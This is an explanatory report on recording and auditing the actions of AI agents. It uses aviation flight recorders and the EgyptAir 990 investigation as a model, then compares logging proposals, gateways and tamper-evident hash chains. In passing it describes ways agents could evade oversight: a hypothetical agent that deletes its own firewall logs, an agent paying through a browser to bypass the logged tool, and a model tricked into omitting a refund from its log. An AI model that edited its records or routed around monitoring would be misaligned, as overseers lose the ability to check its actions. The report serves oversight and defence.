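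McGregor (2020) reports in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that aviation fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and he credits part of that decline to continual study of past accidents. Better engines, training and air traffic control must account for much of the rest, and the effects of each are hard to separate.

### EgyptAir flight 990: good data and no motive

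On 31 October 1999, an EgyptAir Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The US Navy recovered both flight recorders from the seabed. Three of the voice recorder's four channels held usable sound, and the recording ran for 31.5 minutes, from the take-off clearance almost to the end of the flight.

The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) matches the two recordings second by second. The plane carried a spare crew because the flight was long, and the relief first officer had taken the right-hand seat early. The elevators in the table are hinged surfaces on the tail that point the nose up or down.

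| Time | Flight data recorder | Voice recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 01:48:18 | Level flight at 33,000 feet | Sound like the cockpit door as the captain leaves |
| 01:48:40 | Level flight | Relief first officer says quietly, "I rely on God" |
| 01:49:45 | Autopilot disconnects | No warning tone, which indicates that someone disconnected it by hand |
| 01:49:53–54 | Throttles move to idle, elevators move sharply nose-down | He has just repeated the phrase, and goes on repeating it as the dive begins |
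| 01:50:06 | Elevators have moved further nose-down | Captain, returning: "What's happening?" |
| 01:50:21–27 | Elevators split, one up and one down; fuel switches move to cutoff; throttles move to full power | Captain: "Did you shut the engine(s)?" |
| 01:50:31–37 | Elevators stay split | Captain repeats, "Pull with me" |
| 01:50:37–38 | Recording stops | Recording stops |

Both recorders stopped because the engines no longer supplied electricity. Radar shows that the aircraft then climbed back to about 25,000 feet before its final descent, but neither recorder captured that part of the flight.

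The flight data recorder stored the positions of the levers but not who moved them. Investigators had to infer that with help from the voice recording. The captain was surprised when the engines didn't respond, so he had probably pushed the throttles forward himself without knowing that someone had cut the fuel. At the same moment, the left elevator briefly sank back, which fits a captain taking one hand off the control column to reach the throttles. Interpreting the `svc-support` log line for the sofa refund requires the same kind of inference.

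Investigators also looked for a mechanical fault by simulating four possible elevator failures and comparing the results with the recorded movements. None matched, and the crew could have recovered the aircraft in all four cases. The NTSB concluded that the crash resulted from the relief first officer's control inputs. It added, "The reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined."

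Egypt disagreed with the NTSB. Annex 13 had given Egypt the investigation because the crash happened over international waters and the aircraft was registered in Egypt, which then delegated the work to the NTSB. The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* says that the NTSB often ignored the Egyptian investigators' contributions. It denies that the dive was deliberate and points to sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the right elevator's controls. It also suggests that the pilot may have been avoiding another object, a possibility the authority says it couldn't test without US radar data. The aviation journalist Learmount found that the two sides agreed only on the aircraft's flight path.

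Both countries had a stake in the findings, since EgyptAir belongs to the Egyptian state and the largest US manufacturer built the aircraft. The evidence supports the NTSB's account of the controls much better than Egypt's. The NTSB's account explains the split elevators, the fuel switches and the relief first officer's failure to answer the captain, while the Egyptian report concedes that a definitive conclusion about a mechanical cause was not possible. But Egypt objected mainly to the idea that the crash was deliberate, and the NTSB reached no conclusion about intent.

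The voice recording didn't settle the motive. Translators first gave the phrase the relief first officer repeated as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds like a farewell, and later changed it to "I rely on God". Egyptian officials told the NTSB that people say it every day when they begin a task. A speech study found that the pitch of his voice rose by no more than 25% during the dive, compared with as much as 65% for the captain. The NTSB reasonably argued that such calm didn't fit a pilot surprised by a malfunction, but it doesn't show what he wanted.

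The group that transcribed the recording could not agree on three syllables that someone spoke shortly before the first "I rely on God". Four Arabic speakers heard words similar to "control it", one English speaker heard something like "hydraulic", and the five other members found the syllables unintelligible.

### What carries over to AI agents

Several designs for agent records are named after the flight recorder, and parts of aviation's system seem worth copying. A regulator or industry body could set a minimum list of fields for every tool call, such as the time, the request, the result, the model version, the running copy of the agent and any approval. The harness could record these fields without involving the model. Companies could also review ordinary runs, as airlines do with ordinary flights. This is probably more realistic than fully investigating every mistake. The NTSB took over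 17 months to report on the Alaska accident and 28 on EgyptAir, which is too long to spend on a mistake involving an $1,800 sofa.

A fixed list of measurements would be less informative for agents. Eighty-eight measurements describe an aircraft well because physics limits what it can do. Much of what an agent reads and writes is text, so a field called "request" could contain a refund, a line of code or a letter to a customer, and an investigator has to read it to find out. McGregor, writing about collecting incidents, similarly notes that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, whereas companies can use AI systems anywhere.

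Investigators of EgyptAir 990 could also list the ways an elevator might fail, because engineers had designed it and knew its parts, and then simulate each failure and check it against the data. When a language model treats 45 days as within a 30-day limit, investigators have no comparable list of parts to work from.

An airliner has one set of controls and one pair of recorders, whereas a supplier can run thousands of copies of the same agent at once, start them in seconds and delete them when they finish. If a bad instruction reaches all of them, investigators will have many examples of the same error, which helps. But the copies may also exchange messages, and separate records for each copy would not show how a false statement spread between them.

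Aircraft and AI agents differ even more in who can alter the record. A pilot can stop a flight recorder but can't edit it, and the stop is visible. An agent with wide permissions may be able to change or delete its own log, like the hypothetical patching agent that cleaned up firewall records because an insider asked it to. An armoured box and a one-way flow of data prevent the pilot from editing the record, but an agent's supplier has to build that protection in software and keep it working.

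AI also lacks most of aviation's institutions. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka studied a public AI failure database modeled on aviation's records. They note that such databases have no investigators and rely mainly on news reports. Since the database began collecting official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one.

An agent's reasoning trace partly resembles a cockpit voice recording. Pilots speak to coordinate. They announce what they are about to do, and a colleague who hears a mistake can object. A model writes its trace for itself, usually with nobody to answer. In one respect the trace may be closer to the action than speech is, because the model produces its next output from text that includes the trace, but the stated reasons may still not have determined the result. The nearest thing to a reasoning trace on the EgyptAir recording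 is a phrase that one man repeated so quietly that the headset microphone missed it. Investigators from both countries studied it for more than two years without agreeing on what it showed.

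## What records have been proposed for AI agents?

In 2017, before today's AI agents, the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots, which they called an "ethical black box". It would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant data about its internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

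A recorder can sample a robot's sensors and motors at fixed intervals, much as a flight recorder samples an aircraft's. An agent that works entirely in software has less to sample, and its history is a series of separate events, such as a policy search or a payment. Recent proposals therefore mostly specify what to record about each event. They differ on which events to include and how much text to keep.

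### Traces that engineers already keep

Many developers start with the tracing software they use for debugging. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for the data this software records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. For the sofa refund, one span might cover the whole conversation, with smaller spans inside it for each run of the model, the order lookup, the policy search and the payment. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model and the tool, so one company's dashboard can read traces from another company's agent.

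An engineer could use such a trace to see that the policy search was slow or that the model called the refund tool twice. But *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that OpenTelemetry spans and similar commercial products assume a cooperative operator. The supplier writes the trace, reads it and can change it. Nian and colleagues find the same weakness in AgentOps, a published scheme for agent traces that draws on a survey of 17 tools. AgentOps defines detailed span types but has no method for tracing responsibility or protecting the record.

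Tracing can still serve as a foundation for an audit trail, because it already does the hard engineering work of detecting each tool call and recording it in a consistent form. A company could add approvals, policy checks and tamper protection to the data it already collects.

### Changes and approvals before the refund

A trace of the refund wouldn't show who had approved the agent's instructions. Ojewale and colleagues propose a trail for this earlier history. It covers the training of the underlying model, then the selection, adaptation, launch and monitoring of a particular version.

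The design has three layers. The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code in the tools engineers already use. One emitter might write an event when someone starts to fine-tune a model (train it further on a company's own data), and another when someone edits the standing instructions. The store layer keeps these events in order in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. In the use layer, an auditor can check that the log is intact, filter it by model or launch date, and compare two versions. The log can also record the auditor's exports as events.

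Software can't capture a manager's decision, so people write some of the events themselves:

- An *approval* authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the launch of a new version.
- A *risk waiver* allows an exception to the normal controls, with limits on its duration or scope.
- An *attestation* is a statement about the system, for example that the company has a licence for its training data.

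Each of these events records the person responsible, their reasons, and the model or dataset concerned. At the retailer, a waiver might show that a manager had let the agent pay refunds without a date check until the end of September because the check kept crashing. That would explain the sofa refund to the accountant in a way no payment log could.

Ojewale and colleagues also describe a hypothetical health system that uses an AI assistant to draft notes after doctors' appointments. Several months after the launch, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, and the assistant drafted many of the notes. The audit trail would show when engineers changed the template for follow-up plans and whether doctors had to review each draft. Staff would still have to read the patients' charts to learn whether a missing line in a note had caused a delay.

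Much of this history may belong to the model's developer, which won't want to share its training logs. The developer could instead publish a signed reference to a log entry, with the model's version and a few other harmless details. The supplier could link its own records to that entry without seeing the rest of the log.

The researchers built part of the design as an open-source Python library. It records training runs, new datasets and requests to a model, and has a command-line tool for approvals, waivers and attestations. For each request, it stores the time taken and fingerprints of the text, with an optional short preview. The library shows that the recording is technically easy, but the researchers leave field experiments to future work. It's unclear whether managers would write honest reasons for a waiver or enter a stock phrase such as "business need" every time.

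They also say that audit trails provide "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". Suppose the log shows that an engineer changed the policy search at 9:00 and the agent paid the refund at 10:42. The change is an obvious possible cause, but the agent might have paid anyway. To find out, the retailer would have to test the agent with the old search.

Nian and colleagues object that this trail covers the life of a model and leaves out what an agent does while it runs, such as tool calls, retries and delegation to other agents. The objection is mostly fair. The library does record requests to a model, but the accountant couldn't tell from a fingerprint of a request which tools the agent used. For the sofa refund, the trail could identify the version of the agent and the person who approved it, but it might contain nothing about the $1,800.

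### What an auditor needs from a single run

Nian and colleagues begin with the auditor's verdict and work backwards to the evidence it requires. They set five conditions:

- *Action recoverability*: the record includes the actions that matter to company policy, in enough detail to reconstruct them. A log that mentions a database query but omits its contents and result fails this condition.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record includes the stages around those actions, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.
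- *Policy checkability*: the record has the information needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution*: an auditor can trace an action back through tools and agents to the person who started it.
- *Evidence integrity*: an auditor can detect changes to the record.

Policy checkability has a useful consequence for anyone designing a log. A check against the record can end in three ways: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough to decide. The paper states this formally. Let π be a rule and L the log:

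```
If π needs a field f, and f is missing from every relevant entry in L,
then π(L) = ⊥   (undecidable)
```

Checking the retailer's rule for late refunds requires the delivery date, the refund date and the approval. If the log doesn't record approvals, nobody can use it to tell whether any late refund was allowed, however many entries it has. The paper describes this as "not a deep result", but it suggests that a company should write down its rules before choosing what to log. The result applies only to rules that software can check.

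The paper defines measures for each condition, such as the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the log, but doesn't say what score is good enough. It also proposes an "Auditability Card", on which developers would state how their agent meets each of the five conditions and what happens if the logs are missing.

Nian and colleagues argue that current agents fall short. They cite a code scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which both write software. The scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could allow an attacker to run commands or steal data.

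This is weak evidence about audit trails. The scanner looked for security flaws, and the authors argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce records that an auditor can trust. But an agent could run a dangerous command and still log it perfectly. Members of the same research group also built the scanner, which placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence tier. The scan does support the narrower claim that developers of well-known agents have neglected basic security, and it would be surprising if they had taken more care over their logs.

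The group also tested a fallback for when the logs have disappeared. Software adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, and someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text. In the sofa case, it might show that the summarising agent wrote "exception granted", but not whether a supervisor had told it to. The supplier would also have to install the software before anything went wrong.

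### The sofa refund in eight fields

*Agent Flight Recorder* has the most detailed format for a single action. Its software intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight fields. The agent refunded the customer in three tool calls: an order lookup, a policy search and the refund itself. The table shows a possible entry for the refund, with invented values. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text, and changing even one letter of the text changes the hash.

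| Field | Entry for the refund | Opening question |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes a refund of $1,800 for order 48213 | What happened? |
| Policy evaluation | Amount limit, version 7: allow | What happened? Who authorised it? |
| Human approval | None | Who authorised it? |
| Execution | The tool sends a refund request for order 48213 and $1,800.00 | What happened? |
| Effects | The payment system returns "OK" and a payment number | What happened? |
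| Context provenance | Order record, hash `41c7…`; policy page, hash `9e02…`; customer history, hash `b85d…`; live system | Why did the agent do it? (in part) |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software, the refund tool and any add-ons | Is the record trustworthy? Why did the agent do it? (both in part) |
| Delegation provenance | No other agent requested the refund | Who authorised it? |

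"Intent" here means the action the model proposed, not the reason for it. Recording it separately from execution helps locate faults. If the model had proposed $180 and the tool had sent $1,800, the accountant would know to look at the tool.

The policy field lists only a check on the amount, so the accountant can see that nothing checked the delivery date. Whoever set up the refund tool should answer for that, whatever the model was doing.

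If a supervisor had approved the refund, the approval field would hold their identity, the time and the prompt they saw. The prompt matters because a supervisor who saw only "Refund order 48213?" might not have known that the refund was late. The paper recommends a digital signature that ties the supervisor to this refund, so that a summarising agent couldn't fill in the field by itself.

The retailer can use the context field to distinguish between some explanations for the refund. It can compare the hash of the policy page with the hashes of saved versions, and a match with last year's page would explain the 60-day window. The hash of the customer history can identify the note that contained "exception granted". Both comparisons work only if someone kept the original text, because the text can't be recovered from a hash.

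A fake approval in the customer's message is harder to find. The paper's definition of context covers retrieved sources and the results of earlier tool calls but doesn't mention messages from users, so a supplier would have to add them. If nothing was wrong with the message, the page or the history, the model probably got the dates wrong, and none of the eight fields would show how. The designers left out the reasoning trace, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

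The code field has a gap too, because its definition covers the agent's software and tools but doesn't mention the model's version. If the supplier rents its model over the internet, the model's developer could replace it and every hash would stay the same.

No single field shows whether the record is trustworthy. Code provenance can help confirm which software was running, but protection against later changes comes from links between entries and from fingerprints that the recorder publishes on a blockchain.

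*Agent Flight Recorder* tested whether structured fields make an investigation easier by planting failures in artificial logs and searching for them. A text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct one. A text search for the delegation behind a harmful action returned 13 matches, again with one correct.

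Any database with sensible columns would probably produce a similar result. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, and they compared their system with plain logs instead of a mature audit product. They acknowledge that the improvement partly reflects the search software. They also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, but only to measure speed and storage. The 38 events in those runs included no approvals or delegations, so the fields for recording them have been tested only on artificial cases.

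### How much of the text to keep

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format that would work with any company's agent. Every entry has twelve required fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of event and the outcome. The seven event types include tool calls, decisions, delegation and errors. Being blocked counts as an outcome, so the log would include attempts that failed a policy check.

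The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no official standing. The IETF's status page listed the March version of Sharif's draft as an individual submission that no part of the organisation had taken up. The August version expires in February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

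To protect privacy, the format requires the log to store hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. In Sharif's example, an agent checks a recipient against sanctions lists, approves a £500 payment and sends it. The entry for the decision includes the amount, a confidence of 0.97 and a reference to a payment policy. It also records that the agent considered two alternatives, but not what they were. The details sent to the payment tool, which would include the recipient, appear only as a hash.

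An investigator with only this log could establish the order of events but little about their content. The draft also has an optional field for a hash of the agent's reasoning. The retailer could use the hash to check that a reasoning trace later produced by the refund agent's supplier was the original, but only if the supplier had kept the trace. The draft allows companies to keep the full text in a separate system but doesn't require it.

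The hashes keep the log small. Sharif estimates that an agent that logs 10,000 entries a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes of storage, while a log that saved the full context at every step would grow much faster.

The draft also overstates its value for SOC 2 reports by claiming that a continuous, tamper-evident trail satisfies the monitoring criterion, CC7.2. That criterion requires a company to watch for anomalies and analyse them, so keeping a log is not enough if nobody reads it.

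FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* instead lets companies vary the amount of detail with the risk. FINOS is an open-source foundation for the financial industry, and its guidance has four tiers:

- **Tier 0** keeps almost nothing beyond basic security logs. It suits low-stakes work that people check anyway, or cases where leaked data would do more harm than a missing record. The company must write down why it chose this tier.
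- **Tier 1** keeps prompts, data sources, tool calls and outcomes, so that staff can reproduce a problem in a test system. It covers what happened but not why.
- **Tier 2** adds reasoning, which the agent must write before each tool call.
- **Tier 3** adds the full business and customer context, tamper-evident storage and live monitoring.

The refund agent could fall into either of the top two tiers, since FINOS recommends tier 2 for decisions that affect customers and tier 3 for fully autonomous systems. Both tiers cost more, because the model has to generate extra text and the company has to store it. Some model providers hide their models' reasoning, and FINOS says that companies using such models cannot fully reach tier 3.

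The tiers add tamper protection to a detailed record, but a company can have either without the other. A tier 1 log has readable prompts but need not be protected against changes, while Sharif's format has that protection but no readable prompts. For the sofa refund, the tier 1 log would probably be more useful, as long as the retailer trusted the supplier. In a lawsuit between them, the retailer might prefer Sharif's format, but only if the full text also survived somewhere.

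The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes auditability one of its ten principles for managing agents. It is closest to the upper FINOS tiers because it calls for reasoning traces. It also calls for developers to record how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions, which is much harder. A harness can save the policy page the model read, but it can't observe how much the page affected the refund.

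### The proposals compared

The table below covers the five proposals that describe a record in some detail. The second column gives the older practice each part most resembles.

| | Older practice | Ojewale and colleagues | Nian and colleagues | *Agent Flight Recorder* | Sharif | FINOS, tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | Accounting for changes, aviation for actions | A change to a model or its settings, or a manager's decision | An action that matters to policy | A tool call, approval or delegation | One of seven types of event | A decision by the agent |
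| Who writes it | Aviation | Emitters, and staff for approvals | Software between the model and its tools | Software that intercepts tool calls | The agent or, preferably, a separate gateway | Not specified |
| Approvals | Accounting | Approvals, waivers and attestations | A separate stage of the run | Approver, prompt and time | Referrals to people, and their interventions | Human input and approval |
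| Context | Aviation | Versions and settings | Stages of the run, including retries | Hashes of sources and tool results | Hashes of inputs | Full business and customer context |
| Reasoning | Aviation (voice recorder) | People's reasons only | Not required | Deliberately excluded | Optional hash | Text, if the provider reveals it |
| Integrity method | Both | Hash chain, optional signatures | Hash chain and signatures | Hash chain and public blockchain | Hash chain, optional signatures | Tamper-evident storage, method left open |
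| Evidence that it works | | Partial prototype | Separate tests of the authors' own tools | Artificial logs, and five real runs for speed and storage | Estimates of speed and storage | None given |

The parts of these proposals that resemble accounting mostly concern permission. A named person approves a change, gives a reason and can't later remove the entry unnoticed, as with Ojewale and colleagues' waivers. The parts that resemble aviation concern the sequence of events, which software records automatically as it happens. *Agent Flight Recorder*, for example, records intent, execution and effects in that order.

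A company could combine the two fairly easily. If each tool call included the agent's version identifier, the accountant could trace the $1,800 refund to that version's approval, and from there to any waiver that applied. This would also fill the gap in the code field if the approval named the model.

The agreement between these five proposals offers limited reassurance because their evidence is thin. Manufacturers have to show that flight recorders survive impact, fire and seawater, but none of the proposals reports a trial in which independent investigators used its records to settle a real dispute. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a complete audit on any working system.

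### Why the model should not write its own record

The simplest way to get a log would be for the supplier to add a sentence to the model's standing instructions, such as "record every refund and the reason for it". This would be a poor audit trail, because the model might omit an entry or record something that didn't happen. A customer who tricked the model into paying a refund could also trick it into leaving the refund out of the log.

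The model also doesn't directly observe what its tools do, but only writes a request and later reads whatever the harness sends back. If it requested a payment of $1,800 and a faulty tool paid $18,000 but returned only "OK", an honest entry by the model would still record $1,800.

The harness can write the record instead, or the supplier can put a gateway between the agent and its tools. A gateway is separate software that every tool call has to pass through. For the sofa refund it would work like this:

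1. The model writes a tool call for a refund of $1,800, and the harness sends it to the gateway.
2. The gateway checks the call against the company's rules.
3. Before anything else happens, the gateway records the call and its decision to allow it, block it or wait for a supervisor.
4. If the decision is to allow it, the gateway passes the call to the payment system.
5. The gateway records the result in a second entry.

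Recording the decision before the payment matters if something breaks. If the payment system crashes after step 4, the log still shows that the gateway allowed a refund, and the accountant can see from the missing second entry that they need to ask the payment company whether the money left. A log written only after successful payments would have no entry for this refund.

Sharif's first version had no rule about when entries should be written. Developers who had built software with it pointed out that a company could write an entry after a payment and present it as proof that a check came first. The August version requires every entry to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, it also requires an entry before any payment, change to outside data or delegation to another agent.

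A gateway doesn't have to slow an agent down much. In tests described by Nian and colleagues, a gateway called Aegis, which some of them built, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, while a language model typically takes at least a second to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped about six of 500 harmless calls. Because the researchers selected the attacks themselves, the delay is probably a better guide to real use than the perfect blocking rate.

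Sharif allows agents to write their own logs in less secure settings and recommends a separate component elsewhere, arguing that such a component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". Separation does limit the agent's influence over the log, but the supplier runs the gateway and may want to hide an expensive mistake. The draft partly addresses this by suggesting that someone other than the agent's operator, such as an outside auditor, should control a second copy of the log.

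Independence also trades off against detail. A gateway in front of the payment system receives the request for $1,800, but not the policy page or the customer's message. The harness has all three because it assembles the context, but it is part of the system under investigation, and an attacker who takes over the agent may control it too. The supplier could have the harness save the context and the gateway save the tool calls, with a shared number to link them. The retailer could then at least check the harness's record of each payment against the gateway's.

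Even a well-placed gateway records only the requests that reach it. Some agents can write and run their own programs, and the gateway may record only the command that starts a program, not the thousand file changes the program then makes. If the refund agent could also open the payment company's website in a browser, it could pay a customer without calling the refund tool, and the gateway in front of that tool would not record the payment.

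## How can an outsider tell that the record is intact and complete?

Suppose the supplier's gateway recorded the $1,800 refund correctly, and the supplier sends the retailer its log three weeks later. The supplier could have edited any line in the meantime. Simple cryptography makes such edits detectable if someone outside the supplier kept a short fingerprint of the log from before the edit. But the retailer needs records from someone other than the supplier to find a refund that was never logged.

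### Three entries in a chain

The hashes, or fingerprints, that identify a policy page can also protect a whole log. *Agent Flight Recorder* and Sharif both use SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a hash of 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. (Someone can still work out a short text, such as a refund amount, by hashing every likely value until one matches.)

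In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and h_i is the hash of entry i:

```
h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))
```

Here are the agent's three tool calls in the sofa case as a chain, with invented hashes cut to four characters. Nothing comes before the first entry, so the software uses zeros in place of a previous hash.

```
1  look up order 48213: delivered 31 July       h1 = H(entry 1, 0000) = 5c1e
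2  policy search: last year's page, 60 days     h2 = H(entry 2, 5c1e) = a07b
3  refund $1,800: OK                            h3 = H(entry 3, a07b) = e93d
```

The retailer checks the log by recomputing each hash from the text and comparing it with the stored hash. Suppose an employee of the supplier wants to hide the outdated policy page so that the model appears to have got the dates wrong.

1. The employee changes entry 2 to "current page, 30 days". H(entry 2, 5c1e) now gives 3f88, but the log still contains a07b, so the check fails at entry 2.
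2. The employee replaces a07b with 3f88. Entry 2 passes, but the check fails at entry 3, because H(entry 3, 3f88) gives 71c4 and the log contains e93d.
3. The employee replaces e93d with 71c4. There are no more entries, so the whole chain passes.

A longer log offers little extra protection. By Sharif's estimates, preparing and hashing an entry takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so the employee could rewrite a million entries in under two minutes.

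However, if the retailer received the hash e93d on the day of the refund, it can see that the chain now ends in 71c4 instead. The retailer needs only that one hash to check all three entries, because each hash depends on everything before it. The mismatch proves that somebody changed the history, but it doesn't show which entry they changed or why.

The employee could also delete entry 3 and leave the first two alone. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design DNA, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. A log with its last entries deleted therefore still looks complete. The retailer needs to know the original number of entries as well as the latest hash.

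### A witness outside the company

Brian Kuan's open-source package halo-record runs inside an agent and keeps a hash-chained log of its actions. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes tampering that the chain can't reveal, in which an operator deletes a day of embarrassing entries, recomputes the hashes and hands over a consistent file. The remedy is a witness, an outside party that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. A witness doesn't need to see the entries, so using one doesn't require disclosing customer data.

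The project's page, *halo-record*, says that anyone can verify, without trusting whoever produced the log, that nobody altered it. That is true only if the witness is independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if an operator runs an append-only log on its own systems, a verifier still has to trust the operator. According to Help Net Security, Kuan plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service, and most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the software.

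Even an independent witness can miss entries that are removed before it next collects the numbers. If it collects them at midnight, the supplier has more than 13 hours to remove the record of a refund that the agent paid at 10:42.

### Proving one entry without showing the rest

The supplier may keep one log for 500 customers. To check an early entry against the latest hash, the retailer would need every entry after it, including other companies' refunds. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries it looks like this:

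```
                  root = H(b1, b2)
         b1 = H(a1, a2)      b2 = H(a3, a4)
         a1        a2        a3        a4

         (a1 to a4 are the hashes of entries 1 to 4)
```

Suppose the retailer already holds the root and wants proof that entry 3 was in the log, called an inclusion proof. The supplier sends entry 3 and two hashes, a4 and b1. The retailer hashes entry 3 to get a3, combines it with a4 to get b2, and combines b1 with b2. If the result matches the root, entry 3 was in the log.

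Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a log of 1,024 entries has ten levels of pairing and a proof needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for a log of a million entries needs only 20 hashes. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies this method across the internet.

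An inclusion proof can't show that something is absent. The supplier can prove that the sofa refund is in the log, but it would have to open the rest of the entries to prove that the log has no other late refund.

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines the two structures. It chains individual events, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of, say, 100 events, and then chains the batches. If M_t is the root of batch t, the software publishes this value:

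```
R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))
```

If the supplier removed a whole batch, the next value would no longer match. The software also encrypts each event with its own key, so the supplier can open three events for an auditor and leave the other 997 unreadable.

### What each kind of witness asks you to trust

| Witness | How it works | What the retailer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The supplier signs the latest hash and sends it to its customers | The supplier's signing key, and whoever kept the digest |
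| Timestamping authority | A separate organisation signs the hash together with the time | The authority's key and clock |
| Transparency log | An operator adds the hash to a public list, built as a Merkle tree | The list's operator, and outsiders who check that the list only grows |
| Public blockchain | Many independent computers store the hash | The network, which has to keep running and not rewrite its past |

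A signature stops the supplier from denying that it sent a hash, but not from signing one history for the retailer and another for its insurer. The retailer and insurer would discover this only by comparing what they received. Timestamps have a similar weakness, because the supplier could get them for two versions of the log on the same day and later show whichever suits it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that only a public blockchain lets two companies settle a dispute without agreeing on a witness beforehand. This is mostly right, but the retailer still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the supplier's recorder, which the supplier has to publish somewhere else. The blockchain also holds only 32 bytes for each batch of entries, plus a link to the previous batch. If the supplier loses the entries, those bytes prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

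The cost of publishing hashes depends on which blockchain the supplier uses. The researchers ran 100 transactions on a test network and projected the price for 100,000 events in batches of 100. At the fees and exchange rates they assumed, it came to $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Larger batches cost less but leave recent events unprotected for longer. At one event per second, a batch of 1,000 takes about 17 minutes to fill.

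The retailer and its supplier already have a contract, so they probably don't need a blockchain. The supplier could email a signed message every night with the number of entries and the latest hash, and the retailer could file it. *Agent Flight Recorder* also accepts that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes more sense when an agent deals with companies its owner has never heard of.

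In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes using the services an agent contacts as witnesses to its log. A separate program signs each request that needs a login, and every signature includes the latest hash of the log. The payment company would then hold a hash from 10:42, so the supplier couldn't rewrite the earlier entries that afternoon without detection. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

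### How well one recorder detected tampering

*Agent Flight Recorder* also has the most detailed measurements. The researchers generated artificial logs of up to 10,000 events and added protection one layer at a time. They then attacked the logs in four ways: editing an event, deleting one, swapping two, and creating a fork (a second history that shares its beginning with the first).

| | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Full system, with blockchain |
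|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits detected | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletions detected | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swaps detected | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forks detected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Median time per event | 20 µs | 48 µs | 49 µs | 48 µs |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 477 bytes | 512 bytes | 512 bytes |

The overhead is too small for any customer to notice. It is about 27 microseconds (millionths of a second) more than a plain log takes. The paper's summary gives about 48 microseconds as the added time, but that is the total. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds, because the software closes a batch and signs a blockchain transaction. In the replays of five real coding runs, the median time rose by about 14 microseconds.

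The 90% figure is less meaningful than it looks because it depends on how many positions were tested. The researchers edited and deleted events at ten positions, and the chain missed only the changes to the last event, because no later event contained its hash. In a log of 10,000 events, only changes to the newest event would go undetected, but that may be the event a guilty operator most wants to change.

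These edits were also clumsy, since the attacker changed an event without recomputing the later hashes, whereas the employee in the sofa example recomputed them. The fork test is closer to the sofa example because the second history has correct hashes throughout. The chain and the Merkle trees detected none of the forks, but the full system detected all of them by comparing each one with the hashes already on the blockchain.

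As with their search tests, the researchers devised the attacks themselves and compared the software only with plain logs. The results show that the software works as the mathematics predicts. Because the researchers didn't test signed digests or timestamps, the results don't show that a blockchain works better than a nightly email.

### After a break-in

A witness can protect an entry only if the entry was true when the software wrote it. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) aims to protect what a machine has already logged in case an attacker later takes it over. The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the example of an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts the bank.

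The wallet and the bank start with the same secret key. For each entry, the wallet uses the current key to compute an authentication code over the latest hash in the chain. It then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't compute the earlier keys from it. The attacker can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, so the bank will notice when the wallet next makes contact.

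This protects an honest supplier against an intruder, but a dishonest supplier could still deceive the retailer by altering its software to keep the first key and then forging the entire log.

Schneier and Kelsey were clear about the limits. Once an attacker controls the machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, which requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or paper. (They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.)

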